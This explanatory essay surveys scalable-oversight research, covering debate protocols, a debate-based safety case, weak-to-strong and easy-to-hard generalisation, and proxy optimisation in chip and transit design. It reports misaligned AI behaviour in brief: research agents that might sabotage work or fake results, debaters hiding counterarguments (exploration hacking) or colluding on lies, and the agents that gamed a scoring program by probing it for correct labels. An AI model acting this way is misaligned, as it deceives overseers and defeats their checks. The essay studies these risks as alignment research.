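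Suppose Alice splits the earlier estimate with 4,096 items four ways at each of six levels. Bob is sure that the total is wrong but has no idea where the error is, so he gives each of the four parts a 1 in 4 chance of containing it. At the next level each part has a 1 in 16 chance, and at the bottom each item has a 1 in 4,096 chance. These probabilities are consistent with each other and right on average. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she gains nothing by betting against them, and the obfuscated argument no longer wins.

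Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for any strategy Alice might use. There is always a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than Alice and whose estimates she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per split, so Alice has to split claims into a few parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find one.

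The protocol is harder on an honest Alice. Suppose that all 4,096 items are correct, but Bob dishonestly gives each a 1 in 4,096 chance of being wrong and concludes that the total is wrong. Alice can show only that Bob's estimate for one item was off by a tiny amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that small errors in the parts have only a limited effect on the whole. They call an argument ρ-stable if

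chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

If a conclusion needs all four of its subclaims, ρ is 4, because a 10% chance of error in each could add up to 40%. If all four are true and the conclusion would still hold with any one of them false, at least two would have to be false for it to fail, so ρ is only 2. Over six levels, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ⁶, which is about 4,096 in the first case, no better than searching at random, and about 64 in the second.

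An honest Alice can win if there is a stable way to split the claim and she can answer every subquestion. An honest Bob can defeat false arguments even if they are unstable. However, the protocol also rejects true arguments that are too unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when the parts of an argument are uncertain human judgements. For mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step invalidates the whole proof, they suggest having a computer check the proof instead.

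The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition. The guarantees still hold only on average across questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees, but for the same class of stable problems.

It is unclear how stable an argument for a transit plan would be. The case for the bus network might still hold if several ridership figures were wrong, but not if the main depot couldn't be built. The theorems also assume that the final human judgement is correct. If people consistently misjudge the single fact at the end, neither protocol corrects them.

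### A safety case and its gaps

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for about 12 hours, doing work that would take humans one to two weeks, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

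| What the developer has to show | What is missing |
|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Evidence that training finds the best strategies, and that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding some of them |
| An agent that plays well is mostly right | A protocol that reliably prevents obfuscated arguments, ideally without requiring stability, and evidence that human judges have few systematic errors |
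| The agent stays honest in use | A substitute for continued training in settings where one mistake could be disastrous |
| The remaining mistakes can't add up to serious harm | Ways to rule out subtle sabotage over a long period, and coordination between runs |

The worry in the first row is called exploration hacking. A debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never trying it, so training could never reward it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

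The last row is difficult because a low average rate of bad actions doesn't rule out sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions in one run. If the mistakes are independent, a run would almost never contain 20 of them. But an agent that took no bad actions in 19 runs and 20 in the next would have the same average.

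Some truths may also be impossible to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising. If a term changes meaning between two subclaims, a falsehood may be easy to defend, because a judge who sees only one of them won't notice. Prover–estimator debate doesn't include the cross-examination that would catch this. Buhl and colleagues also ask how far honest answers to questions would make an agent's actions safe.

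They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They limit their case to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, and to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. A transit plan would fail both conditions, because it requires weighing one group's commute against another's and the city can afford to build only one system.

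When the sketch appeared, researchers had tested debate mainly on reading comprehension, using very simple protocols. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) later found that debate makes models less likely to game the scores of a weaker AI judge. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

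### Resolving the disagreement instead

A debater rewarded for persuading the judge may mislead the judge to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposed replacing the contest with a method borrowed from human mediation. Two AI systems that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five rounds. A weaker model makes the final decision. In the transit example, Alice and Bob would look up the footnote together, and Alice could concede.

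The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as choosing one of the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did better, but not as well as trusting the stronger model, though a judge may not know which model that is. Its advantage over debate was largest with the weakest judges, while with stronger judges debate scored about three points higher.

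The judge had little influence on the result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught the error.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate for systems that may care only about winning. Jiang and colleagues also used existing models without training them on the judge's decisions. Training might change the result, because two systems rewarded for agreeing could learn to agree on whatever the judge will accept. Irving and colleagues raised this concern in 2018 when they advised against rewarding both debaters for honesty. They wrote that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two might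 collude on lies that sound consistent.

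## Training on tasks people can judge and relying on generalisation

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are all meant to produce a better verdict on the transit plan. Other researchers hope that nobody will have to judge the plan. They rely on generalisation, which is how a model behaves on tasks unlike those it trained on. A model that learns to do well on tasks people can judge may also do well on tasks they can't, much as a doctor who trained on routine cases can often treat an unusual one.

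This hope comes in three forms:

| Approach | What the model trains on | What has to carry over | Transit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Hard tasks, with labels from a teacher who is often wrong | The teacher's aim, without the teacher's mistakes | Residents choose between whole transit plans |
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | Easy tasks, with reliable labels | Good judgement, from easy tasks to hard ones | Planners choose between two sites for a bus stop |
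| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A growing range of tasks that software can score | Skill, from checkable tasks to all the others | Software scores timetables and traffic forecasts |

All three assume that a large model has already learned a good deal about the hard task. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. Training then only has to draw out this knowledge, which is much easier than teaching it.

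### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023 there were no language models far beyond their human judges to experiment on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore let a small model stand in for the people:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. It still made many mistakes.
2. The teacher labelled new questions, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels.
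3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a score of 0.75. A student that copied the teacher would also get 60% right and score 0.

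The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
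| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the chatbot's answers |

The confidence reward lets the student keep its own answer when it differs from the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the typical result on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. The chain of models helped in chess but made little difference on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling.

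Reward modelling matters most here because RLHF depends on it. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the poor result on reward modelling as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. He argued that once people are the weak teachers, training on their labels could leave much of a model's ability unused. He also noted that this is an argument by analogy, because people differ from small models, and that in 2024 people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

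### Copying the teacher's mistakes

With the scores from the example above, the teacher gets 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The student might reach 75 by keeping 57 of the teacher's right answers and correcting 18 of the teacher's 40 mistakes. It would then copy the other 22 mistakes and agree with the teacher on 79 questions.

A student that answered every question correctly would match only 60 of the 100 labels, while one that predicted the teacher's answers would match all of them. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the second student. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. The student beats its teacher only if something limits imitation, such as a short training run or teacher mistakes too irregular to learn.

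Their students did imitate their teachers, often agreeing with them at a higher rate than the teachers were right, which can happen only if the two share mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that peak required the correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels gained only about 5 points.

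*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reproduced this pattern in a small simulated network. With 20,000 weak labels, the student became almost perfectly accurate, and it agreed with the labels no more often than its teacher was correct. Further training made it agree with the labels more often but lowered its accuracy. Based on mathematical bounds, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly recommends using a good teacher and not training on its labels for too long.

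How much the student copies also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. In early tests by Burns and colleagues, students generalised better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but that may be because a small model's errors are hard for a large model to reproduce, whereas a model trained on the writing of millions of people is very good at predicting people. It would easily learn, for example, that judges are impressed by monorails. In the factual-question experiments described earlier, the trained model likewise picked up a judge's consistent bias but not a grader's arbitrary errors. Human judgement errs systematically on hard-to-supervise tasks, so the labels contain the kind of mistake that a student copies most readily.

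Several later methods try to identify which labels are reliable. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats this as a data selection problem, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) looks for reliable labels when the student's questions differ from those the teacher trained on. These methods need some evidence that a label is wrong. If every judge confidently prefers the monorail, that evidence has to come from what the student has already learned.

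### Good labels on easy tasks

Developers can avoid wrong labels by collecting only those that people get right. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They sorted science questions, general-knowledge trivia and maths problems by measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their score resembles the performance gap recovered, but its starting point is the same large model without any training:

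supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

The starting point matters because a large untrained model may already beat a weak teacher. Even by this stricter measure, easy questions usually gave 70–100% of the benefit of hard ones, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. The researchers concluded that the examples draw out what a model already knows, and did not claim that they teach new skills. In one test, easy questions gave better results on hard questions than hard ones did, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

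The benefit shrank as the training questions became easier relative to the test questions. For college science and maths questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the performance gap, while training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model to score solutions to competition maths problems from the three easier levels of a five-level collection. The reward model then scored attempts at problems from the two harder levels, for which training used no answers. A small model that learned from these scores solved 34.0% of a test covering all five levels, compared with 31.4% for the best model of the same size that had learned by imitating solutions from every level. The reward model's skill may have carried over because it scored each step as well as the final answer, and a step in a hard solution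 can look much like a step in an easy one. It is less clear whether a transit plan has steps of this kind.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) challenged these results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty by which questions AI models get wrong, using the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with a model and a question in place of the two outputs, so the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty.

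They divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the rest. The models improved most on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. On one broad benchmark, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups but got worse quickly in the harder half.

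The results disagree partly because the studies define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found almost no relation between most human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models, so the hard questions that Hase and colleagues used may have included many that were easy for a model. Oversight depends on the human measures, though, because people can label whatever is easy for people, including some tasks that are difficult for models. Kordi and colleagues also started with models already trained to follow instructions, which presumably left less knowledge for easy examples to draw out.

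Training on a broad mix of difficulties may work better than training on only easy or only hard tasks. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models wrote their own solutions to maths problems and learned from a teacher model's corrections. Students that practised on grade-school problems and students that practised on very hard ones had average scores within two points of each other, and both generally did worse than students given a varied mix. But the teacher model was there to correct them at every level of difficulty.

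### Amodei's case for breadth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects varied training to help models generalise much further. He argued this to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Early language models such as GPT-1 were trained on a narrow range of text and performed badly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, though nobody had trained it to do that.

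Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going the same way. It began with maths competitions, moved on to code and is spreading to many other tasks. The aim of adding tasks is to get models to generalise, so developers don't have to cover every skill. He said he already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

His remaining doubt was about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel, though he was almost certain that there is a reliable path to these as well. If he was wrong, he expected models to master every task that can be checked but only some of the rest. A transit plan, like the mission to Mars, would be one of the tasks that can't be checked.

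Bowkis and colleagues explain the existing evidence differently. Models do well on some tasks that no program can score, such as writing, but people can judge writing well, and models have trained on human feedback about it or on their own critiques. Their skill may come from that feedback and owe little to training on maths and code. Comparing models trained only on tasks a program can score with models that also received human feedback would help to separate the two explanations, but only for tasks whose results somebody can judge.

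### AI agents take on the problem

In 2026, AI agents nearly closed the gap on a task much like the one where Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and after five days and about $18,000 they had a method that recovered 97%.

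One of their other methods, which recovered 78%, shows how a student can overrule its teacher. It treats each label as evidence and weighs it against the student's own opinion before training. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time on questions like this. The odds of A against B are then

(0.8 × 0.4) : (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 : 0.12

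so A still has a 73% chance. The method estimates the teacher's reliability on each question, using signs such as how confident the teacher is and whether the student's opinion holds when the prompt changes. The student then trains on the combined probabilities.

This works only if the student already tends to prefer the right answers. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspected that they had elicited those preferences poorly, since they had asked only for a choice of A or B without any reasoning. The agents' best method did carry over to judging maths solutions and computer programs, while another method carried over to maths but failed on programs.

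In August 2026, Anthropic described a follow-up in which agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. Their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. As in the first project, the agents could measure their progress.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. They tested the computer programs by running them, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. An agent would also change its prediction for one question, resubmit the whole set and work out the correct label from whether the score went up. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. They had chosen the chatbot task for the main experiment because such tricks worked less well on it, and they recommended testing any method the agents find on entirely new data.

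### Where the experiments use the answers

None of the weakly taught students trained on correct answers, but the people and agents who designed the training relied on those answers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they set aside their largest model and about half of the language benchmarks for later. Wen and colleagues' agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that compared them with the correct answers and returned the gap recovered. The agents used those scores to decide which ideas to keep, but no such program exists for transit plans.

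A city also couldn't calculate the gap recovered, because that requires the accuracy of the teacher, the student and the ceiling model. Without correct answers, it could measure only how often the student and teacher agree. In the earlier example, they agreed on 79 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One of them must be right on each of the other 21, but the agreement rate doesn't show which. The student's score could therefore be anywhere from 39, if the teacher were right on all 21, to 81, if the student were. Calculating this range also requires the teacher's score, 60 in this example, which the city wouldn't know.

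The experiments may also have been easier because many of the test questions, or similar ones, had probably appeared in the large models' training text. That text would not contain knowledge of how to plan a transit system better than any human planner, and such knowledge might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues ran a partial test of this with images. They used labels from an old image classifier to train a stronger model that had already learned from unlabelled pictures, and the stronger model did much better than the classifier. This suggests that weak labels can draw out abilities that were never demonstrated in a model's earlier training data, though people can easily check what a picture shows.

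Hase and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They needed reliable labels to test their models, so their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can settle, such as open problems in science.

### How to validate a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues turn this limit into a general objection. They call the task that matters the true task, and the easier task used for training the training proxy. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is honest, and the training proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model has learned to predict unreliable tests. To find out whether its skill carries over to the true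 task, someone has to judge the experiments it designs, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

For the city, the proxy task used in training might be forecasting passenger numbers on existing bus lines. A model could become excellent at this and still design a bad network, because a new network changes where people live and work. People could easily check the forecasts, but they wouldn't learn from them that the design was bad.

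Despite this objection, a model trained on bus forecasts might generalise well and produce a superb plan, but the city would have no good reason to rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to respond.

One approach is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it. If researchers knew which skills carry over from which training tasks, they could trust a model on the true task without testing it there. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Daniel Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid relying on generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of task, because neural networks do it unreliably and researchers understand it poorly. He had since become interested in what would follow if researchers did understand it.

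Such a theory is still a long way off. Burns and colleagues could not explain why their student models did so much better on language benchmarks than on reward modelling, and studies of easy training data disagree about how far its benefits reach. Researchers would also have to test a theory on tasks with known answers before using it on tasks without them, and the theory itself would have to justify extending the results from one to the other.

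The other response is to check the true task occasionally with a stronger form of oversight, such as debate or a judge with AI helpers. This may be too slow and expensive for every training signal but practical for a small sample. In 2023 Leike described giving every output a small, independent chance of inspection. If the sample is random, overseers can use it to draw conclusions about the outputs that nobody inspected. Suppose a city's overseers examine 100 of 10,000 plans and find nothing wrong. If 3% of the plans were bad, they would find none in the sample only about 5% of the time, so the true figure is probably lower. But 3% would still mean 300 bad plans, and the calculation assumes that the overseers can recognise a bad plan.

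Leike also proposed training two models, one through generalisation from easy tasks and the other through scalable oversight, and using each method to check the model trained with the other. Disagreements would show where at least one model had gone wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both models might have learned the same human mistakes.

In his 2024 talk, Leike suggested a way to check a model without knowing the right answer. Someone deliberately damages an output so that it is almost certainly worse, then sees whether the model prefers the original. For instance, a planner could remove the depot from a bus plan. Leike warned that it is difficult to make such flaws look natural. A model that spots a missing depot may still overlook the flaws that planners overlook.

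Unlike training directly on the same oversight, occasional checks don't reward the model for exploiting the overseers' mistakes. This advantage disappears if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, because they could end up selecting a model whose errors the overseers can't see. Wen and colleagues' agents used their scoring program in much the same way.

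## Optimising measured results instead of human judgement

For decades, engineers have used computers to plan bus routes and lay out chips, and they rarely need anyone to recognise a good design on sight. They choose quantities that matter, such as travel time or power consumption, and write a program that estimates them for any proposed design. A search algorithm then looks for the design with the best estimates. The engineers build that design, or a prototype of it, and take measurements to check the estimates.

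From this point of view, comparing two transit maps by eye is the wrong way to choose between them. A planner has to guess how long people will wait and how many will have to change buses, but a simulator can work through every trip in the city. If the results disappoint, engineers can improve the simulator or add a quantity they forgot to measure. The results also don't depend on whether a design looks impressive, as a monorail might, or strange.

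The measured quantities are still proxies, so the value of optimising them depends on how closely they match what people want. The match is much closer for chips than for transit.

### Placing the parts of a chip

A modern chip contains millions of tiny logic gates and a smaller number of large blocks, mostly memory, which engineers call macros. Where the macros go affects the chip's speed, size and power consumption, and experts can spend weeks arranging them. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* that trains an AI agent to do this. They had described an earlier version in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It works as follows:

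1. The agent receives a list of the chip's components and connections, and an empty canvas divided into a grid.
2. It places the macros one at a time.
3. A conventional algorithm fills in the logic gates, treating tightly connected gates as clusters.
4. Software scores the finished layout, and the agent learns from the score.

The agent gets no reward until the last step, when it receives

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

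The software estimates the wire length for each group of connected components by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adding its width to its height. If three connected components sit at grid positions (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Congestion measures how much wiring passes through the busiest parts of the chip, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The engineers choose the weights λ and γ.

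The measured quantities need weights because they conflict. *MaskPlace* (2022), which describes a later chip placement method, gradually lowered the congestion it allowed on a test chip and found that the wires got longer. Below a certain limit, the method could hardly find a valid layout because the wires still needed space.

Customers want a chip with good speed and power consumption, not the three quantities themselves. Engineers learn a chip's speed and power consumption only after further design stages, which can take hours or days for one layout, and the agent has to try many thousands of layouts. Researchers in this field call the weighted sum the "proxy cost".

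The agent also gets faster and better at placing new chips as it trains on more examples. Google reported that, after this training, the agent could produce layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. Google used the method in designing its own AI processors and later named it AlphaChip.

### The dispute over the baselines

Critics soon asked whether simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, would have done just as well. It makes small random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the layout's score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that worsen the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. Mirhoseini and colleagues had used it as a baseline and beaten it, but that would have been easy if they hadn't tuned it well.

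Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, built a stronger annealing program for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). It starts from two kinds of layout, one with the macros in a spiral around the edge and one with them packed in from a corner. It runs many searches and keeps the layout with the lowest proxy cost. Google had not published its code for calculating that cost, so the researchers wrote their own and used Google's program for the final score. The annealing program often matched or beat the AI agent.

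Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics hadn't run the method as published. They said the San Diego team had trained the agent from scratch on each chip, although learning from earlier chips was the method's main advantage. They said the team had also used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older kinds of chip. They also wrote that Google had already used AlphaChip in several generations of its processors.

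The complaint about pre-training is fair, but Google didn't release a pre-trained model until 2024, so the critics could not have used one. Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing would have done worse on the same chips. Outsiders can't check this because the designs are secret.

The San Diego group also found that layouts with lower proxy costs did not consistently run faster or use less power once commercial tools had completed the later stages of the design. An algorithm could therefore achieve a lower proxy cost than its competitors without producing a better chip.

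This is the same weakness a reward model has when its judges are wrong, but chip engineers can detect it. They complete a few dozen designs, compare the proxy with the results, and change the proxy if they don't match. Both sides of the dispute accept power, speed and area as the test of who is right, so neither has to ask which layout looks better.

### AI chip design in 2026

The dispute hasn't held back the industry. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview from a Chinese business news site, reports that AI is cutting the time needed to design a chip from 18–24 months to under a year. The team behind AlphaChip founded Ricursive, which was valued at $4 billion after its first major funding round. Other start-ups sell training environments that turn engineers' feedback into scored practice tasks. Huxiu considers data the main obstacle, because most real designs never leave the companies that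 made them.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, the first chip it designed for itself, and had improved processor cores based on the open RISC-V standard. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) had already visited OpenAI's laboratory and run their own benchmark on the finished chip, as they described in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. OpenAI had sent the design to the factory about 16 months after hiring the chip's first engineers.

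The benchmark shows that the chip is good, but not how much of that is due to AI, since OpenAI's engineers designed it with the models' help. AI did more of the work on Redwood, an AI accelerator from the start-up Architect Labs. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system did the rest of the design and verification in under two weeks. Redwood runs AI models, but so far only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another chip. This tests the design's logic, but not how Redwood would behave as manufactured silicon, where so many of the designs in the Siemens survey had problems.

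Even with so little human work, people had to specify what Redwood should do. If they left out a requirement, the AI system would have no way to take it into account, as with security in Leike's example of the chip designer.

### Circuits that nobody can interpret

Engineers usually build radio-frequency circuits, which send and receive wireless signals, from familiar templates and adjust the shapes by hand. The Princeton group designed the random-looking wireless chips without those templates.

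*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with the behaviour an engineer wants and works backwards to a shape for the metal on a chip. The method represents the metal as a grid of small squares, each filled or empty. A 20 by 20 grid allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns. Calculating how a pattern affects a radio signal normally requires a slow physical simulation, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the answer almost instantly. A search algorithm then tries patterns and keeps those whose predicted behaviour is closest to the target.

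In the group's more recent work, an engineer specifies requirements such as frequency, bandwidth, gain (how much the circuit strengthens a signal) and power efficiency, according to the trade magazine Electronics For You. An image-generating model then takes about six minutes to produce a layout ready for manufacture, according to Toohey's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (2026). The prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes software from a second group, at the University of Southern California, that also produces layouts resembling QR codes, without human help and in days instead of months.

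These designs would probably have lost if the training signal had been engineers' comparisons of layouts, because they look wrong to an expert. The researchers could ignore that because they had three increasingly reliable tests: the neural network's prediction, a full simulation and a measurement of the manufactured chip. The later tests are necessary because the search can find patterns that the neural network wrongly predicts will work. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, told Electronics For You that the AI sometimes produces flawed designs and that people still have to check for them.

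ZME Science, a science news site, points out that circuits engineers don't understand may fail in unforeseen ways, and that the fault would be harder to trace. Someone who knows why a circuit works can often predict what will happen when it gets hot or when another transmitter is nearby. With a random-looking pattern, engineers know only what they have simulated or measured, so they have to think of conditions such as heat and interference in order to test for them.

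### Designing a bus network

Transport researchers use a version of this approach in the transit network design problem. They describe a city as a set of stops connected by streets, with a travel time for each street and the number of people who want to travel between each pair of stops. An algorithm then chooses a fixed number of bus routes.

The standard tests are five small, synthetic cities. Christoph Mandl published one in 1980, with 15 stops, and Christine Mumford published four more in 2013, the largest with 127. Three of Mumford's cities take their number of stops and routes from real cities, which gives them "a degree of realism", according to *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design* (2025). That work trains a neural network to build routes, generates many networks for each city and keeps the one with the lowest cost:

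cost = α × passenger cost + (1 − α) × operator cost

Passenger cost is the average trip time. Operator cost depends on how much driving the routes require. Both are rescaled so they can be added together, and the weight α sets how much passenger cost matters relative to operator cost. The algorithm must also meet practical limits, such as a maximum number of stops per route.

Even the trip time includes a value judgement. *Learning Heuristics for Transit Network Design and Improvement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds five minutes for every change of bus, as a reasonable estimate of how much passengers dislike changing. A 22-minute trip with one change counts as 27 minutes and ranks below a direct trip of 25. If passengers minded a change only as much as two extra minutes, the same trip would count as 24 and rank above the direct one. Researchers keep the five minutes partly so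 that their results can be compared with earlier work, but a city would have to find out how much its own passengers mind changing.

Here are two networks with their rescaled costs:

| Network | Passenger cost | Operator cost | Total at α = 0.7 | Total at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

At α = 0.7, network A wins because its trips are short. At α = 0.4, network B wins because it is cheap to run. The two totals are equal at α = 4/7, or about 0.57. The simulator can supply all four costs, but they don't show which network the city should build.

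### Choosing the weights by comparison

People may find it hard to say whether α should be 0.5 or 0.6, but they can say which of two outcomes they would rather have. Someone who prefers A to B must have an α above 0.57. Another network, C, has a passenger cost of 0.2 and an operator cost of 1.0. It beats A only if α is above 0.67, so if the same person prefers A to C, their α lies between 0.57 and 0.67.

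Two answers have narrowed the range to a tenth of its original width. If software can keep finding pairs that split the remaining range in half, seven consistent answers are enough to narrow the full range to within one percentage point of α. Hopper's backflip took about 900 comparisons because the reward model had to learn what a backflip was as well as how much people liked it. Real answers won't always be consistent, especially when the two totals are nearly equal, but the Bradley–Terry formula can average out random mistakes here as it does in RLHF.

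This is a much easier job for the judge than comparing maps. The simulator has already forecast the travel times, so the judge only has to say how much extra travel time is acceptable to save a certain amount of money. The judges who wrongly preferred the monorail in the three-plan example would see how slow their trips would be. Lang and Forré wanted to learn people's values from one description of an output and apply them to a more accurate one. Here, people and the algorithm use the same description, so the judge's false beliefs about the plan no longer matter, though mistakes in the simulation still do.

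Comparisons can also reveal that the formula is wrong. Suppose network D has a passenger cost of 0.5 and an operator cost of 0.55. It beats A only if the weight α is below 0.56 and beats B only if α is above 0.6, so it can never beat both. Yet a city might reasonably prefer D to both as a compromise, since neither of its costs is as high as 0.6. No value of α fits that preference, so engineers would have to replace the weighted sum, for instance with a rule that penalises a cost more steeply as it rises.

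### What the measures omit, and whose travel they count

A judge who sees only passenger cost and operator cost can't object to anything those two numbers leave out, such as crowding, safety at night, years of construction noise, or whether a person in a wheelchair can use the stops. Researchers can add some of these as further measures, each with its own weight. They could also show judges the whole plan, which might help them notice something missing, but the judges would then be prone to the same errors as before when judging maps.

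Averages can hide a great deal too. Suppose 900 commuters live near the centre of a city and 100 people live on its outskirts:

| | Central commuters | Outlying residents | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Network 2 | 25 minutes | 40 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

An algorithm that minimises average travel time picks Network 1, which saves each commuter 5 minutes but adds 40 minutes for each outlying resident. Improving the simulator would not settle whether that is fair.

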